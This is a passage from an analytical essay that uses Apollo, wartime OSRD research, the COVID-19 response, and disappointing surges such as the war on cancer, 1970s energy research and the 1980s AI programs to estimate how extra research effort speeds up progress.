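Reaching the Moon on time gives one date. A measure of rocket performance would show progress before, during and after the surge. The most obvious candidate is the mass a rocket can put into orbit:

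- The first American satellite, launched in January 1958, weighed 14 kilograms.
- The Atlas rocket that put John Glenn into orbit in February 1962 carried a capsule of about 1.35 tonnes.
- The Saturn V, first launched in November 1967, could put about 140 tonnes into orbit, including its partly fueled third stage.

Payload therefore rose about a hundredfold in the four years before Apollo's money had much effect, and another hundredfold in the nearly six years after that. By this measure, the surge did not speed up progress. But the early rise is misleading, because the United States had already developed the Atlas as a missile and only had to adapt it, while later increases required new rockets.

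Much of the increase also came from building a bigger rocket. An Atlas delivered about 1% of its launch weight to orbit, and a Saturn V between 4% and 5%, so payload per tonne of rocket rose about fourfold, partly because the Saturn V burned hydrogen in its upper stages. Half a century later, the Falcon Heavy is rated at about 4.5% when flown without recovering its boosters. Chemical fuels hold a limited amount of energy, and the engineers of the 1960s had already come close to the most a rocket can do with them.

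Maximum payload fell after the surge. The last Saturn V flew in 1973, and the space shuttle, which entered service in 1981, could lift less than 30 tonnes. The research production function predicts slower growth after a surge, but not a fall in the technology level, A. Engineers still knew how rockets worked, but governments stopped paying for a rocket that had no other customers. Maximum payload depends on demand as well as technology, so it is a poor index of A.

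Cost per kilogram is closer to what economists mean by productivity. The Planetary Society puts the Saturn V's total cost at $80 billion in 2025 dollars. Divided among 13 launches of 140 tonnes each, that is about $44,000 per kilogram, including development. Similar calculations for the shuttle give more than $50,000, so the cost including development had not fallen a decade after Apollo. The Saturn V rocket alone cost much less, with common estimates of roughly $5,000 per kilogram in 2021 dollars. Launch prices fell below $3,000 only in the 2010s, with SpaceX's Falcon 9. NASA had designed the Saturn V to carry astronauts by a deadline, not to make launches cheap.

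### What the spending did for the economy

*Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) finds that NASA's contracts enlarged the industries that received them but had only modest economic effects. It is the most careful test of the claim, often made by politicians, that Apollo proves a large research program makes the whole economy more productive. The 2023 draft describes the method in detail.

NASA chose its contractors for their ability, so if the aircraft industry in Los Angeles grew faster after winning contracts, it might have done so anyway. Kantor and Whalley therefore needed a measure of which places were suited to space work that did not depend on NASA's choices. They based it on declassified CIA assessments of Soviet space technology, which describe what a space program requires without reflecting the strengths of American companies.

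They compared the scientific terms in these documents with the text of US patents from before 1958. This gave each industry in each county a score for how closely its inventors' earlier work resembled space technology. They classed a county's industry as having high space capability if its score was above the median. The sample covers 19 manufacturing industries in 86 urban counties between 1947 and 1992.

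The estimate then takes three differences. Kantor and Whalley compare high-capability with low-capability places, before and after the space race began, and in space industries (transportation equipment and electronics) as against other industries. With H and L for high and low capability, and Δ for the change in an outcome after 1958:

effect = (ΔH − ΔL) in space industries − (ΔH − ΔL) in other industries

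The first bracket removes anything that affected an industry everywhere, such as a national boom in electronics. Subtracting the second removes anything that favored high-capability places in general, such as a better-educated workforce. Transportation equipment and electronics received 89% of NASA's spending on manufacturing contractors, so other industries are a reasonable comparison. Before 1958, space industries in high-capability places were not growing faster than the comparison predicts, which supports the design.

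In the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), an interview about the published results, Kantor reports that employment, capital and value added (the value of output minus the cost of materials) grew by 35% to 50% in the exposed industries. Other industries in the same counties did not benefit, and neither did neighboring counties. Kantor and Whalley found little evidence that the exposed industries became more productive. These industries produced more because they used more workers and machines. The effects were not much larger in the late 1980s and early 1990s, although new technologies often take decades to spread.

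They also calculated a fiscal multiplier, the extra output for each dollar the government spends. It was about 0.3, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for government spending in general, according to Florida State University, where Kantor works. Their 2023 draft estimated 1.6, against a typical local figure of 1.8. Such a large revision is a reason not to rely on the exact number. But in both versions the multiplier is below the benchmark for ordinary spending, and strong technological spillovers should have pushed it above. The draft's productivity estimates were also close to zero.

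The method could miss some benefits. It leaves out universities, NASA's own laboratories and industries other than manufacturing. Its measure of productivity uses revenue, so a better product sold at the same price does not register as a gain. Most importantly, a comparison between places cannot detect an improvement that reaches all of them equally. For example, Apollo's guidance computer used a large share of the integrated circuits made in the United States in the early 1960s, which helped manufacturers improve production. If cheaper circuits then helped companies everywhere, the comparison group gained as much as the exposed industries did.

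Studies of the whole country find much larger gains from public research in general. ITIF's *CHIPS Act Could Boost US Productivity* (2025) reports that Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens estimated returns of 140% to 210% on federal nondefense research, which includes medical and basic science as well as space. That estimate is compatible with a low return on Apollo's contracts. Kantor argues that the Moon program combined existing ideas and developed them faster, but produced little new fundamental knowledge. A 1972 survey of space scientists, which the draft cites, likewise described NASA's contribution to technology as mostly incremental.

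### A goal reached and productivity raised

A program can land people on the Moon without raising productivity much. A program with a fixed goal has to solve every problem in its way, whether or not the solutions are useful for anything else. Apollo needed a heat shield to bring its capsule back from the Moon, but a car manufacturer had almost no use for one. To raise productivity, a solution has to be cheap and useful enough that many businesses adopt it and produce more with the same inputs. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government was the customer for both Apollo and the atomic bomb, so neither had to succeed in a market.

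The A in the research production function therefore means different things in the two cases. For the landing, it is the ability to complete one mission, and a historian can estimate how much sooner NASA gained that ability because of the surge. For the economy, it is output per unit of input, on which Apollo had little measurable effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress in a decade refers to technology across the economy, so NASA's success in meeting a deadline is weak support for it. Apollo is more relevant to a forecast of how soon researchers could reach a particular level of AI software performance.

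Concentrating on one goal can also take researchers away from other goals. Kantor and Whalley traced inventors through their patents and found that those in space industries moved toward places suited to space work. When NASA opened its new center in Houston, only about a tenth of its 6,000 scientists, engineers and administrators came from the area. The rest had left jobs or turned down offers elsewhere, and Apollo's accounts don't include what they would have invented there.

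## What did the emergency programs of 1940–45 and 2020–21 show?

The bomb and the Moon landing each give us one date to compare with a counterfactual. Two other surges in research effort covered many projects at once. During the Second World War the US government paid scientists to work on hundreds of military and medical problems, and in 2020 researchers around the world turned to COVID-19. In both cases we can count projects across a whole field, including the ones that failed.

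### The Office of Scientific Research and Development

In June 1940 Vannevar Bush took President Roosevelt a one-page proposal to put civilian scientists to work on new weapons. The committee Roosevelt approved had eight members and no other staff. A year later it became part of a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which also covered medicine.

The economists Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, describe how the agency worked. It paid universities and companies to do research instead of hiring researchers itself. Its contracts stated a problem and left the method to the contractor, and work usually started weeks or months before anyone signed. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, give its spending by fiscal year, which then ran from July to June:

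| Fiscal year | OSRD spending ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 1941 | 6.2 |
| 1942 | 39.6 |
| 1943 | 142.5 |
| 1944 | 162.5 |
| 1945 | 167.5 |
| 1946 | 17.9 |

Spending rose 23-fold in two years and peaked at 27 times its starting level. It totaled $536 million, about a quarter of the Manhattan Project's cost.

Estimates of how much this increased American research vary widely. NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020) reports that OSRD more than doubled the government's previous spending on science. Gross and Sampat put the increase at a factor of 10 to 100. Common estimates put all federal research spending in 1940 at around $70 million to $80 million, most of it for agriculture and the military's own laboratories. OSRD spent a little over twice that in its best-funded year, so the lower figure seems right for the government as a whole. The higher one fits research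 by outside contractors, which the government had hardly funded except in agriculture. American companies were also spending more than $200 million a year of their own money on research, so OSRD probably increased the country's total by only about half.

People were scarcer than money. By October 1941, OSRD projects had involved 78% of the country's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists, based on a standard directory of scientists. OSRD's yearly spending later rose to more than four times its 1942 level, but the number of top physicists involved could have grown by at most 28%. Some may have moved from part-time to full-time work, but most of the later growth must have come from students, engineers, less prominent scientists and equipment. This shortage is better documented than the one people at Los Alamos complained of, and it means the 27-fold rise in spending overstates k.

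OSRD gave most of its work to a few institutions that could start quickly. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) received 23% of the money and the California Institute of Technology 17%. Senator Harley Kilgore, the agency's main critic in Congress, thought this concentration limited the range of ideas and would delay results. Nobody can check that claim, because no second agency spread its money more widely.

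### Radar, fuzes and medicines

Radar detects distant objects by bouncing radio waves off them. Physicists understood the principle before the war, but sets using microwaves, the very short radio waves the military needed, were too primitive to use. In the fall of 1940 a British mission brought the United States the cavity magnetron, which produced powerful microwaves. OSRD's predecessor then set up the Radiation Laboratory at MIT. The laboratory started with about 20 scientists that November and was testing sets on the roof by January. It eventually employed nearly 4,000 people and supported work on more than a hundred radar systems. By 1945 the military had bought $3 billion worth of radar.

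Officials considered dividing the laboratory among several universities because it had grown so large, but decided that this would make it less efficient, since the parts of a radar set have to work together and improvements in one affect the others. Drug research, by contrast, went to dozens of separate institutions.

MIT's own history, published in 1946, estimated that five years of work had advanced radar by 25 years, which would be a fivefold speed-up. If effort rose 200-fold, from 20 people to 4,000, the implied λ is 0.30. But the Army, the Navy and private laboratories had worked on radar before 1940. If 200 people were already working on it, effort rose only 20-fold and the implied λ is 0.54. The estimate is also unreliable because the laboratory was judging its own achievements, and the magnetron would have sped up American work even at the old level of effort.

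The proximity fuze was a smaller program, with contracts worth $26.4 million. Until then, anti-aircraft gunners had to guess how long a shell would take to reach its target and set a timer. The new fuze contained a tiny radio set that exploded the shell when it came close to an aircraft. The hard part was making the electronics survive being fired from a gun. The US Navy first used the fuze in combat in January 1943, about two and a half years after work began.

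Medical research received less than 5% of OSRD's budget, according to NBER's *Crisis Innovation*. The best-known success of this research was penicillin, which British scientists had already discovered, purified and shown to be promising. They could not make enough of it in wartime Britain, so in 1941 they came to the United States for help. OSRD's medical committee supported efforts to grow more of the mold that produces penicillin and to work out the molecule's structure so that it could be synthesized.

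Growing the mold worked, and monthly penicillin production rose from about 40 million units in 1942 to 117.5 billion in June 1944 and nearly 650 billion in June 1945. A patient needed roughly a million units, so output rose from enough for 40 patients a month to enough for 650,000. The price of 100,000 units fell from $20 to under $1. These gains came from both better growing methods and new factories, so the 16,000-fold rise in output is weak evidence of the returns to research alone.

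Chemists failed to synthesize penicillin during the war. Gross and Sampat mention a claim that the attempt slowed down fermentation, the approach that succeeded, because companies hesitated to build plants that a cheap synthetic drug might make worthless. The usual calculation of the value of parallel attempts leaves out the possibility that work on one method discourages investment in another.

The malaria program better shows how much research a surge can do without affecting the outcome. Japan had seized most of the world's supply of quinine, the standard treatment. OSRD's researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. One of them, chloroquine, became a very important drug, but it arrived too late for the war. The useful wartime result was the finding by American researchers that atabrine, a prewar German drug, was safe and effective, after which the Army relied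 on it.

### What the war put aside

Bush's first condition for any project was that it help win the war. OSRD favored the atomic bomb over advanced rockets partly because the bomb seemed more likely to be ready in time. James Conant, who ran the weapons side of the agency, wrote afterward that researchers had to rely on existing basic knowledge and that advances in pure science had mostly stopped. Medical researchers moved from peacetime diseases to military ones.

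OSRD achieved its speed by applying earlier discoveries while adding few new ones. Fission was an exception, since nobody could design a bomb without more basic physics. A country can rely on earlier discoveries for five years, but a longer surge would presumably begin to run short of them. Annual counts of wartime inventions do not account for this depletion, and neither do estimates of λ based on them.

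### Patents in the places that got the money

To test whether the surge had a lasting effect on invention, Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, linked OSRD's contracts and inventions to US patent records. Their 2020 working paper of the same title explains the method in detail and covers 2,254 contracts with 461 contractors, which reported 7,910 inventions. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight US patents, more than five times the prewar share.

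They divided the country into clusters, each consisting of one technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. A cluster's exposure is the share of its patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that came from OSRD research. They then estimated, for the years from 1930 to 1970:

ln(patents in year t) = b_t × ln(exposure) + a constant for the cluster + a constant for the year

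The cluster constant removes permanent differences between clusters, such as MIT's presence in Middlesex County, and the year constant removes nationwide changes from year to year. Each b_t measures how much more a heavily exposed cluster patented in that year, compared with its own past and with less exposed clusters. Before the war, b_t had no trend, so OSRD had not simply picked places already growing faster.

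Patenting in exposed clusters jumped during the war, fell back when it ended and then grew for decades. Doubling a cluster's exposure was associated with 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. By then, the most exposed clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD patents. The published article finds that the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. In Middlesex County, an extreme case, communications patents rose nearly 30-fold during the war, fell almost to their prewar level, and by 1965 had risen to more than ten times that level.

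After testing several explanations for the long rise, Gross and Sampat were left with the tendency of researchers and companies to gather where others were already working. New firms appeared in the exposed clusters, existing ones moved research there, and inventors increasingly cited local patents. The rise did not come mainly from inventions that built directly on OSRD patents, or from the companies that had held OSRD contracts. The effect was unchanged after they adjusted for later government funding.

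Some of this growth was diverted from other places. Patenting declined after the war in clusters with little exposure, and the whole effect came from the 5% of counties that had patented most in the 1930s. Gross and Sampat say their estimates measure widening gaps between places. Comparing the US with other countries partly avoids this problem. By 1970, US patenting in the technologies that OSRD had funded most heavily had grown over 50% more than in Britain and France. But American patenting in the least-funded technologies may have fallen slightly relative to foreign inventors', so part of the change may have been a shift between technologies rather than an increase in total invention.

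These results are more encouraging than those for NASA's contracts, which had no clear effect on productivity. The two sets of results measure different outcomes, though, and a patent may or may not make an industry more productive. OSRD also worked on electronics while the technology was young and had many possible uses, and most of the lasting effect was in that field.

Companies in these places kept adding researchers after the wartime surge, so research effort did not return to its old path. The decades of extra patents are therefore partly the result of later effort. They do not contradict the slump that the standard model predicts after a surge, and dividing them by wartime spending would overstate the returns.

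### Where the wartime approach fits

Gross and Sampat think that OSRD as a whole is often a better model for a crash program than the Manhattan Project, which politicians usually ask to repeat, because most crises involve many problems. They consider OSRD most relevant when delay would do great harm and the problems are new. Under those conditions it makes sense to fund competing methods, prepare for production early and have one agency look for gaps between projects.

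OSRD also had advantages that research programs in other crises may lack. Its main customer was the military, which could say what it needed, test prototypes in the field and order its members to use the result. Climate research has to meet the different needs of millions of companies and households, many of which already own equipment that a new technology would replace. Gross and Sampat agree with earlier critics that this makes the bomb program a poor model for climate research, and they expect OSRD's methods to apply only partly.

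COVID-19 was closer to the wartime case, but the research had no single customer, and the research system was far larger. In 2019 the US government spent over $130 billion on research and development, about 50 times OSRD's peak budget, adjusted for inflation. A surge could therefore multiply the work on one disease many times without enlarging the whole system much.

### How fast COVID-19 research grew

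The publications database Dimensions recorded more than 100,000 papers on COVID-19 in 2020, about 4% of the world's research output. Scientists had previously published roughly a thousand papers a year on all coronaviruses, so by this crude measure coronavirus research grew about a hundredfold.

The number of clinical trials grew almost as abruptly. *The scientific chaos phase of the great pandemic*, a review of the first wave of trials, reached its target sample of 1,000 registered studies after about three months. By June 2023 the international register listed 15,834 studies related to COVID-19, compared with 11,764 for HIV and AIDS, 509 for the H1N1 flu and 140 for Ebola.

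Agarwal and Gaule (2022), in *What Drives Innovation?*, use a narrower count of only phase 1 to 3 trials. Phase 1 checks safety and dose, and the later phases test whether a treatment works. They found 1,433 such COVID-19 trials starting in 2020. The disease accounted for 13% of all new trials in March, close to half in April and about a quarter by December.

Research effort is harder to infer from funding. The US vaccine program, Operation Warp Speed, committed more than $10 billion during 2020, while OSRD spent about $9 billion in 2022 dollars over the whole war. But most of the vaccine money paid for very large trials, factories and doses, so it overstates the growth in research even more than the Manhattan Project's budget did.

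### Ten times more trials than the market predicted

Agarwal and Gaule tested whether this response was unusual for a disease of COVID-19's size. They measured the potential market for treatments of 75 other diseases by the number of deaths each causes, giving more weight to deaths in richer countries. A disease with a 1% larger market had 0.43% more new trials a year, so a tenfold larger market went with only about 2.7 times as many.

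To apply this to COVID-19, they assumed that 70% of the world's population would catch it and that 0.5% of those infected would die. A disease that deadly should have attracted about 150 trials in 2020, but the actual number was almost ten times as high. With other assumptions about the death rate and the elasticity, it was between 4 and 26 times as high as expected.

The elasticity of 0.43 relates research effort to the money that companies could hope to earn, not to progress, so it is not an estimate of λ. A low value could mean that good ideas or skilled people are scarce, which would also lower λ. But Agarwal and Gaule point out that it could equally come from cautious managers, or from political pressure to keep prices down on drugs that many people need.

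Agarwal and Gaule also found that the total number of new trials for all diseases rose 38% in 2020, even though the pandemic made it harder to bring patients into hospitals for research. In a summary of their work, they report that trials for other diseases fell by less than 2% over the year. These trials were down around 10% in the second and third quarters but had recovered by the fourth. So most of the COVID-19 trials were additional, and the supply of people able to run a trial was not fixed even over a few months.

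Agarwal and Gaule did not measure the quality of this research. Only about 12% of COVID-19 trials had sponsors that had recently run a trial on respiratory infections. About 70% came from universities, hospitals and other public bodies, most of which had no drug of their own to sell. Agarwal and Gaule also note that a new disease may be unusually easy to expand into because nobody has yet tried the obvious ideas.

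### A vaccine in eleven months

China published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and U.S. regulators authorized the first two vaccines against it that December. The fastest vaccine developed before then, for mumps, took four years in the 1960s, a little more than four times as long.

Much of the research behind the new vaccines was done before the pandemic. These vaccines deliver messenger RNA (mRNA), instructions that the body's cells use to make a piece of the virus. Injected mRNA normally sets off an immune reaction that destroys it, but in 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that a small chemical change largely prevents this. Other scientists spent years developing fatty particles that carry the mRNA into cells. By 2017, researchers working on MERS, a related coronavirus, had found how to hold the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells,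 in the shape that the immune system needs to recognize. In 2020 they could apply the same method to the new virus within days.

If we measure from January 2020, we credit the surge with all of this. The F-1 engine raised the same problem for Apollo, but it is more serious here because no amount of effort in 2020 would have produced these particular vaccines within the year without the earlier discoveries. Agarwal and Gaule note that many of the developers who started early had worked on vaccines for Ebola or SARS.

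The history of Moderna's vaccine shows where the remaining time went:

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Final design to first injection in a volunteer | January 13 to March 16 | 63 |
| First injection to start of the 30,000-person trial | March 16 to July 27 | 133 |
| Start of the large trial to first results | July 27 to November 16 | 112 |
| First results to US emergency authorization | November 16 to December 18 | 32 |

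Vaccine companies normally finish one trial phase, study the results and raise money before starting the next. In 2020 they prepared each phase while the previous one was still running, and some combined two phases in a single trial. Operation Warp Speed paid for factories and doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Gross and Sampat compare this to the wartime fission program. Some of the bets failed. The government ordered 300 million doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine, which US regulators never authorized.

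Early support may also have helped companies start sooner. Agarwal and Gaule tracked 222 vaccine candidates and found that American and Chinese ones moved about two months faster than those from elsewhere. All the candidates had the same potential world market, so differences in potential sales probably don't explain the gap. Agarwal and Gaule suggest that early government funding does, though countries also differed in their companies and scientists.

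Money could not shorten every step of developing a vaccine. Moderna's volunteers received two doses four weeks apart, and the US Food and Drug Administration wanted half of them followed for at least two months after the second. These two waits add up to about 90 of the 340 days. Even if every other step had taken no time, the vaccine would have arrived less than four times as fast.

The large trial also had to wait for people to fall ill, but enrolling more volunteers could shorten this wait. Moderna's first results rested on 95 infections, 90 of them among volunteers given a placebo. With twice as many volunteers, or twice as much virus in circulation, the infections would have come about twice as fast. Spending more on a larger trial can therefore save time, until the fixed intervals between injections and checkups become the limit.

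### Many small trials and one large one

The search for treatments was much less orderly. Doctors at hundreds of hospitals tested the same few existing drugs, usually without coordinating. The best-known was hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug. Cathrine Axfors, Lars Hemkens and colleagues later combined 26 randomized trials of it, with 10,012 patients. One British trial, RECOVERY, supplied 4,716 of those patients, and the other 25 trials averaged about 210 patients each.

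A trial of that size can rarely show whether a drug saves lives. If 25% of hospital patients die under ordinary care and a new drug would reduce this to 20%, a trial needs about 2,200 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 100 patients, the chance is only about 9%. Twenty-two such trials would have enough patients in total, but most would not detect the difference on their own, and their results are difficult to combine if they used different doses and measured different outcomes.

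RECOVERY was designed to avoid this problem. The University of Oxford ran it in more than 170 British hospitals, with so little paperwork that busy doctors could take part. A computer assigned each patient at random to ordinary care or to one of several drugs, and the main outcome was whether the patient was alive after 28 days. All the drugs shared one comparison group, so testing five drugs together takes six groups of patients instead of the ten needed to test them separately.

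The trial enrolled its first patient in March 2020. In early June its investigators announced that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths, and less than two weeks later they reported that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, did. They had compared 2,104 patients who received dexamethasone with 4,321 who did not. Among patients on ventilators, 29% died with the drug and 41% without it. Doctors around the world adopted dexamethasone almost at once.

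Such trials were rare. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the US Food and Drug Administration examined more than 2,000 groups of patients in COVID-19 treatment trials and found that only about 5% were in trials that were both randomized and large enough to give a useful answer. Dozens of teams could therefore work on the same question without any of them answering it, which is more wasteful than ordinary duplication, where the question at least gets answered.

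Researchers had enough patients and doctors but too little coordination. Putting the same patients in fewer trials would have produced more answers sooner, with no more effort. In OSRD's malaria program, by contrast, a central board collected results on compounds from more than a hundred companies and institutions, including some without contracts, and told researchers which compounds to test further. Gross and Sampat argue that the COVID-19 response would have benefited from an agency like OSRD, since the American effort concentrated on vaccines and left gaps elsewhere. Such an agency would have had to work with far more independent institutions than OSRD did, and in several countries.

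### What field-wide counts add

Historians mostly study the single-goal programs that succeeded, but counts across a field include the other attempts. Of the 222 COVID-19 vaccine candidates, about a quarter had reached human trials by the end of 2020, and two had US authorization. Many of the rest were still in development rather than failed, but they had no effect on when the first vaccine arrived. A historian who looked only at Moderna would miss nearly all of the effort to develop a vaccine.

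The value of k also depends strongly on which research one counts. In the same surge, research papers on coronaviruses increased about a hundredfold, while clinical trials for all diseases together increased by a factor of 1.38. The hundredfold figure is the right one for asking how quickly scientists learned about the virus, but the 1.38 is closer to what would matter for medicine as a whole. An increase that small would imply only a modest acceleration even if λ were 1. Nobody has an equally good count of the rest of the field's research during Apollo or the bomb project.

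But papers, patents and trials are partly measures of effort, and they can grow much faster than knowledge does. If Bugin and Woodcock's 5% applied to the 1,433 trials that Agarwal and Gaule counted, only about 70 could have settled whether a treatment worked. Many trials in ordinary years are also too small, so those 70 should be compared with the number of useful trials that a disease of this size would normally attract. COVID-19 drew roughly ten times the expected number of trials, but without that comparison we can't say it produced ten times as many answers.

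## Which research surges disappointed, and why?

Politicians who call for a new Manhattan Project or Apollo are citing programs that worked. Few people cite as models the government-funded surges that missed their goals. The table lists five of them. Its input factor is the growth in the yearly budget after inflation, which can overstate the growth in research.

| Program | Years | Input factor | Goal |
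|---|---|---|---|
| War on cancer | 1971–77 | 2.3 | A cure |
| US energy research | 1974–80 | 3.0 | Less imported oil, among others |
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–92 | No clear baseline | Computers that reason and understand language |
| Strategic Computing (US) | 1983–93 | About 3 | Military machines that see, plan and advise |
| Doubling of the US medical research budget | 1998–2003 | 1.7 | More medical research |

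These factors are small compared with Apollo's, which was about five at its peak, and the bomb program's, which was probably at least 50. At λ = 0.75, tripling the effort makes research 2.3 times as fast, and 1.7 times the effort makes it 1.5 times as fast. A program of this size could match the formula's prediction and still look like a failure to anyone who expected a cure within five years.

### The war on cancer

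In January 1971 President Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million to find a cure for cancer, and compared the task to splitting the atom and reaching the Moon. Congress passed the National Cancer Act that December. The budget of the National Cancer Institute, the government's main funder of cancer research, rose from $233 million in 1971 to $815 million in 1977. Some campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976, the country's 200th anniversary.

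Instead, the cancer death rate, adjusted for the aging of the population, rose until 1991, when it reached about 215 per 100,000 Americans. In 1986 the biostatistician John Bailar and a colleague, Elaine Smith, concluded in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the country was losing the war on cancer. After 1991 the rate fell by about a third over three decades.

Neither trend is a good measure of what research achieved. Much of the rise came from lung cancer, which increased decades after smoking spread, and a decline in smoking explains a large part of the later fall. Survival rates for a single type of cancer better reflect what research can change. A little under 60% of American children who developed the most common childhood leukemia in the mid-1970s lived at least five years, compared with about 90% now. But doctors had worked out the first effective drug combinations in the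 1960s, before the surge, so the surge doesn't account for all of this improvement.

The usual explanation for the missed goal is that nobody in 1971 knew how a normal cell becomes cancerous. Many researchers suspected viruses, and the institute spent heavily looking for them. Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher, compared an all-out effort at that stage to trying to land on the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. In 1976 a group led by Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus showed that a cancer gene carried by a chicken virus came from normal bird cells. Drugs that block the products of human cancer genes reached patients much later, with Herceptin in 1998 and Gleevec in 2001. Government money paid for much of the genetic research behind these drugs, so the surge probably made them available sooner, but nobody knows by how many years.

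### Energy research after the oil shock

Arab oil exporters stopped shipments to the United States in October 1973, and the government responded partly with research. Dooley (2008), in *U.S. Federal Investments in Energy R&D*, gives the following figures in 2005 dollars:

| Federal research on | 1974 ($ million) | Peak ($ million) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All energy | 2,450 | 7,470 (1980) | 3.0-fold |
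| Coal, oil and gas | 143 | 1,410 (1979) | 10-fold |
| Renewable energy | 32 | 1,360 (1979) | 42-fold |
| Energy efficiency | 29 | 511 (1979) | 18-fold |

At its peak, energy research took 0.1% of GDP, a quarter of Apollo's share. According to the Congressional Research Service, both programs averaged $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars, but the energy average covers only the six highest-spending years, 1975 to 1980, while the Apollo average covers all 14 years of its budget, including the smaller budgets at the start and end. The energy money was also divided among reactors, coal, oil shale, solar power, more efficient buildings and other areas.

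The surge ended quickly, with spending falling from $6.6 billion in 1981 to $3.2 billion in 1988, in 2005 dollars. The Reagan administration thought the government should pay only for technologies that the market would not develop in a reasonable time. The largest program cut was the breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. It had cost nearly $16 billion since 1968, over 9% of what the government spent on energy research between 1961 and 2008.

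The best-known failure was the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress created in 1980 to get companies to make oil and gas from coal and shale. The law called for 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and about two million by 1992. In *The Death of Synfuels*, published in Resources, the economist Hans Landsberg calculates that the first target required ten plants, each making 50,000 barrels a day. Nobody had built a plant that size, and each would cost about $4 billion, use 7 million tons of coal a year and employ perhaps 4,000 people.

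Congress set aside $88 billion for the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, with just under $20 billion available immediately, but the corporation closed in April 1986 having achieved very little. Oil prices started to fall in 1982, and most companies dropped their plans for synthetic fuel plants. At the start of 1983, according to Resources' *Synfuels*, companies were building only two major plants, with a combined capacity of 32,000 barrels a day. Both had begun with government help before the corporation existed. Landsberg thought Congress should have made learning the main goal, because the production target pushed the managers toward large plants with untested technology. The corporation is weak evidence about the returns to research because most of what it tried to buy was fuel.

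The National Research Council's *Energy Research at DOE* (2001) is the broadest attempt to add up what the research itself achieved. Its committee examined 39 projects in two areas and estimated their economic benefits in 1999 dollars:

| Research | Cost ($ billion) | Benefits ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency, 1978–2000 | 7 | 30 |
| Coal, oil and gas, 1978–86 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Coal, oil and gas, 1986–2000 | 4.5 | 7.4 |

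Most of the efficiency gains came from three fairly small projects on buildings. In coal, oil and gas, research returned 57 cents per dollar spent while budgets were high and $1.64 afterward. Strongly diminishing returns could explain the difference, but the price of oil explains it at least as well. From 1978 to 1981, over 73% of the fossil fuel money went into making liquid and gas fuels from coal and shale, which would have been worth far more if oil had stayed expensive. The figures are rough because the committee often couldn't separate the government's contribution from industry's.

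### What the surge did for solar panels

Solar panels were one of the least promising parts of the program at the time. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, as Dooley recounts, advised the government to concentrate on solar water and space heating, which was already available. The government went ahead with panels anyway. O'Connor, Loomis and Braun (2010), in *Retrospective Benefit-Cost Evaluation of DOE Investment in Photovoltaic Energy Systems*, traced what happened to their price in 2008 dollars:

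| Year | Cost per watt | Yearly fall since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | $83.86 | – |
| 1985 | $9.40 | 20% |
| 1991 | $6.93 | 5% |
| 2008 | $1.92 | 7% |

The main federal project ran from 1975 to 1985, and a second large one, on manufacturing, began in 1991. Costs fell fastest during the surge and slowest in the gap between the two projects, much as the standard model predicts. But other things changed too. In 1975 the industry made only 0.4 megawatts of solar panels a year, so some of the early savings came from making more of them, and cheap oil after 1985 reduced interest in alternatives.

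O'Connor and colleagues asked company managers and scientists how the technology would have developed without government support. From the answers, they estimated that those ten years of progress would otherwise have taken 22, a speed-up of 2.2 times. If effort rose 42-fold, as federal spending on renewable energy did, the implied λ is 0.21. If effort only tripled, λ would be 0.72. The right figure is unknown because the interviews compared the program with what companies would have done alone, and O'Connor and colleagues did not measure that effort. The Department of Energy also commissioned the study, and many interviewees had worked for companies the department funded, so they had some reason to be generous about the program's effect.

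### Two plans for intelligent machines

In 1982 Japan's industry ministry began a ten-year project to build what it called fifth-generation computers. These were meant to draw conclusions from large stores of facts, understand speech and translate between languages. The planners chose logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the machine works out what follows from them. They wanted a machine that could perform at least 100 million logical steps a second, about a thousand times as many as the workstations of the time. The project started with about 40 researchers and had cost more than $400 million by 1992.

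The engineers carried out much of the hardware plan. They built five prototype machines, the largest with 512 processors working in parallel, and wrote an operating system and a programming language for them. But the machines never held an ordinary conversation or translated reliably. Hardly anyone wanted to buy one, because mass-produced workstations had improved so much in the meantime. The ministry eventually gave the software away.

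The Fifth Generation project alarmed American officials. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $100 million a year for a decade. DARPA roughly tripled its spending on AI between 1984 and 1988. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas describe the initiative's goal as what people would now call artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as humans in every field. DARPA's plan was narrower. The agency promised a vehicle that could drive itself across country, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

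In 1985 the vehicle followed about a kilometer of road at walking pace. It had trouble with shadows and changes in the light, and DARPA gave up on the project a few years later. The program also funded speech recognition and computers with many processors, which made better progress. A new head of DARPA's computing office cut AI funding sharply in the late 1980s, partly because of doubts about the methods then in use. Levin and Maas think DARPA started a large engineering effort before it understood the problem.

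Machines now do most of what the two programs promised, but mainly with neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of data on very fast chips, an approach that was marginal to both plans. Strategic Computing has the better claim to late results. It helped fund self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, and in 1995 one of their successors steered itself for 98% of a trip across the United States. The Fifth Generation's logic machines led to nothing comparable. Some of its researchers went on to good careers, but progress that came thirty years later does not make the project a success.

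### The doubling of the medical research budget

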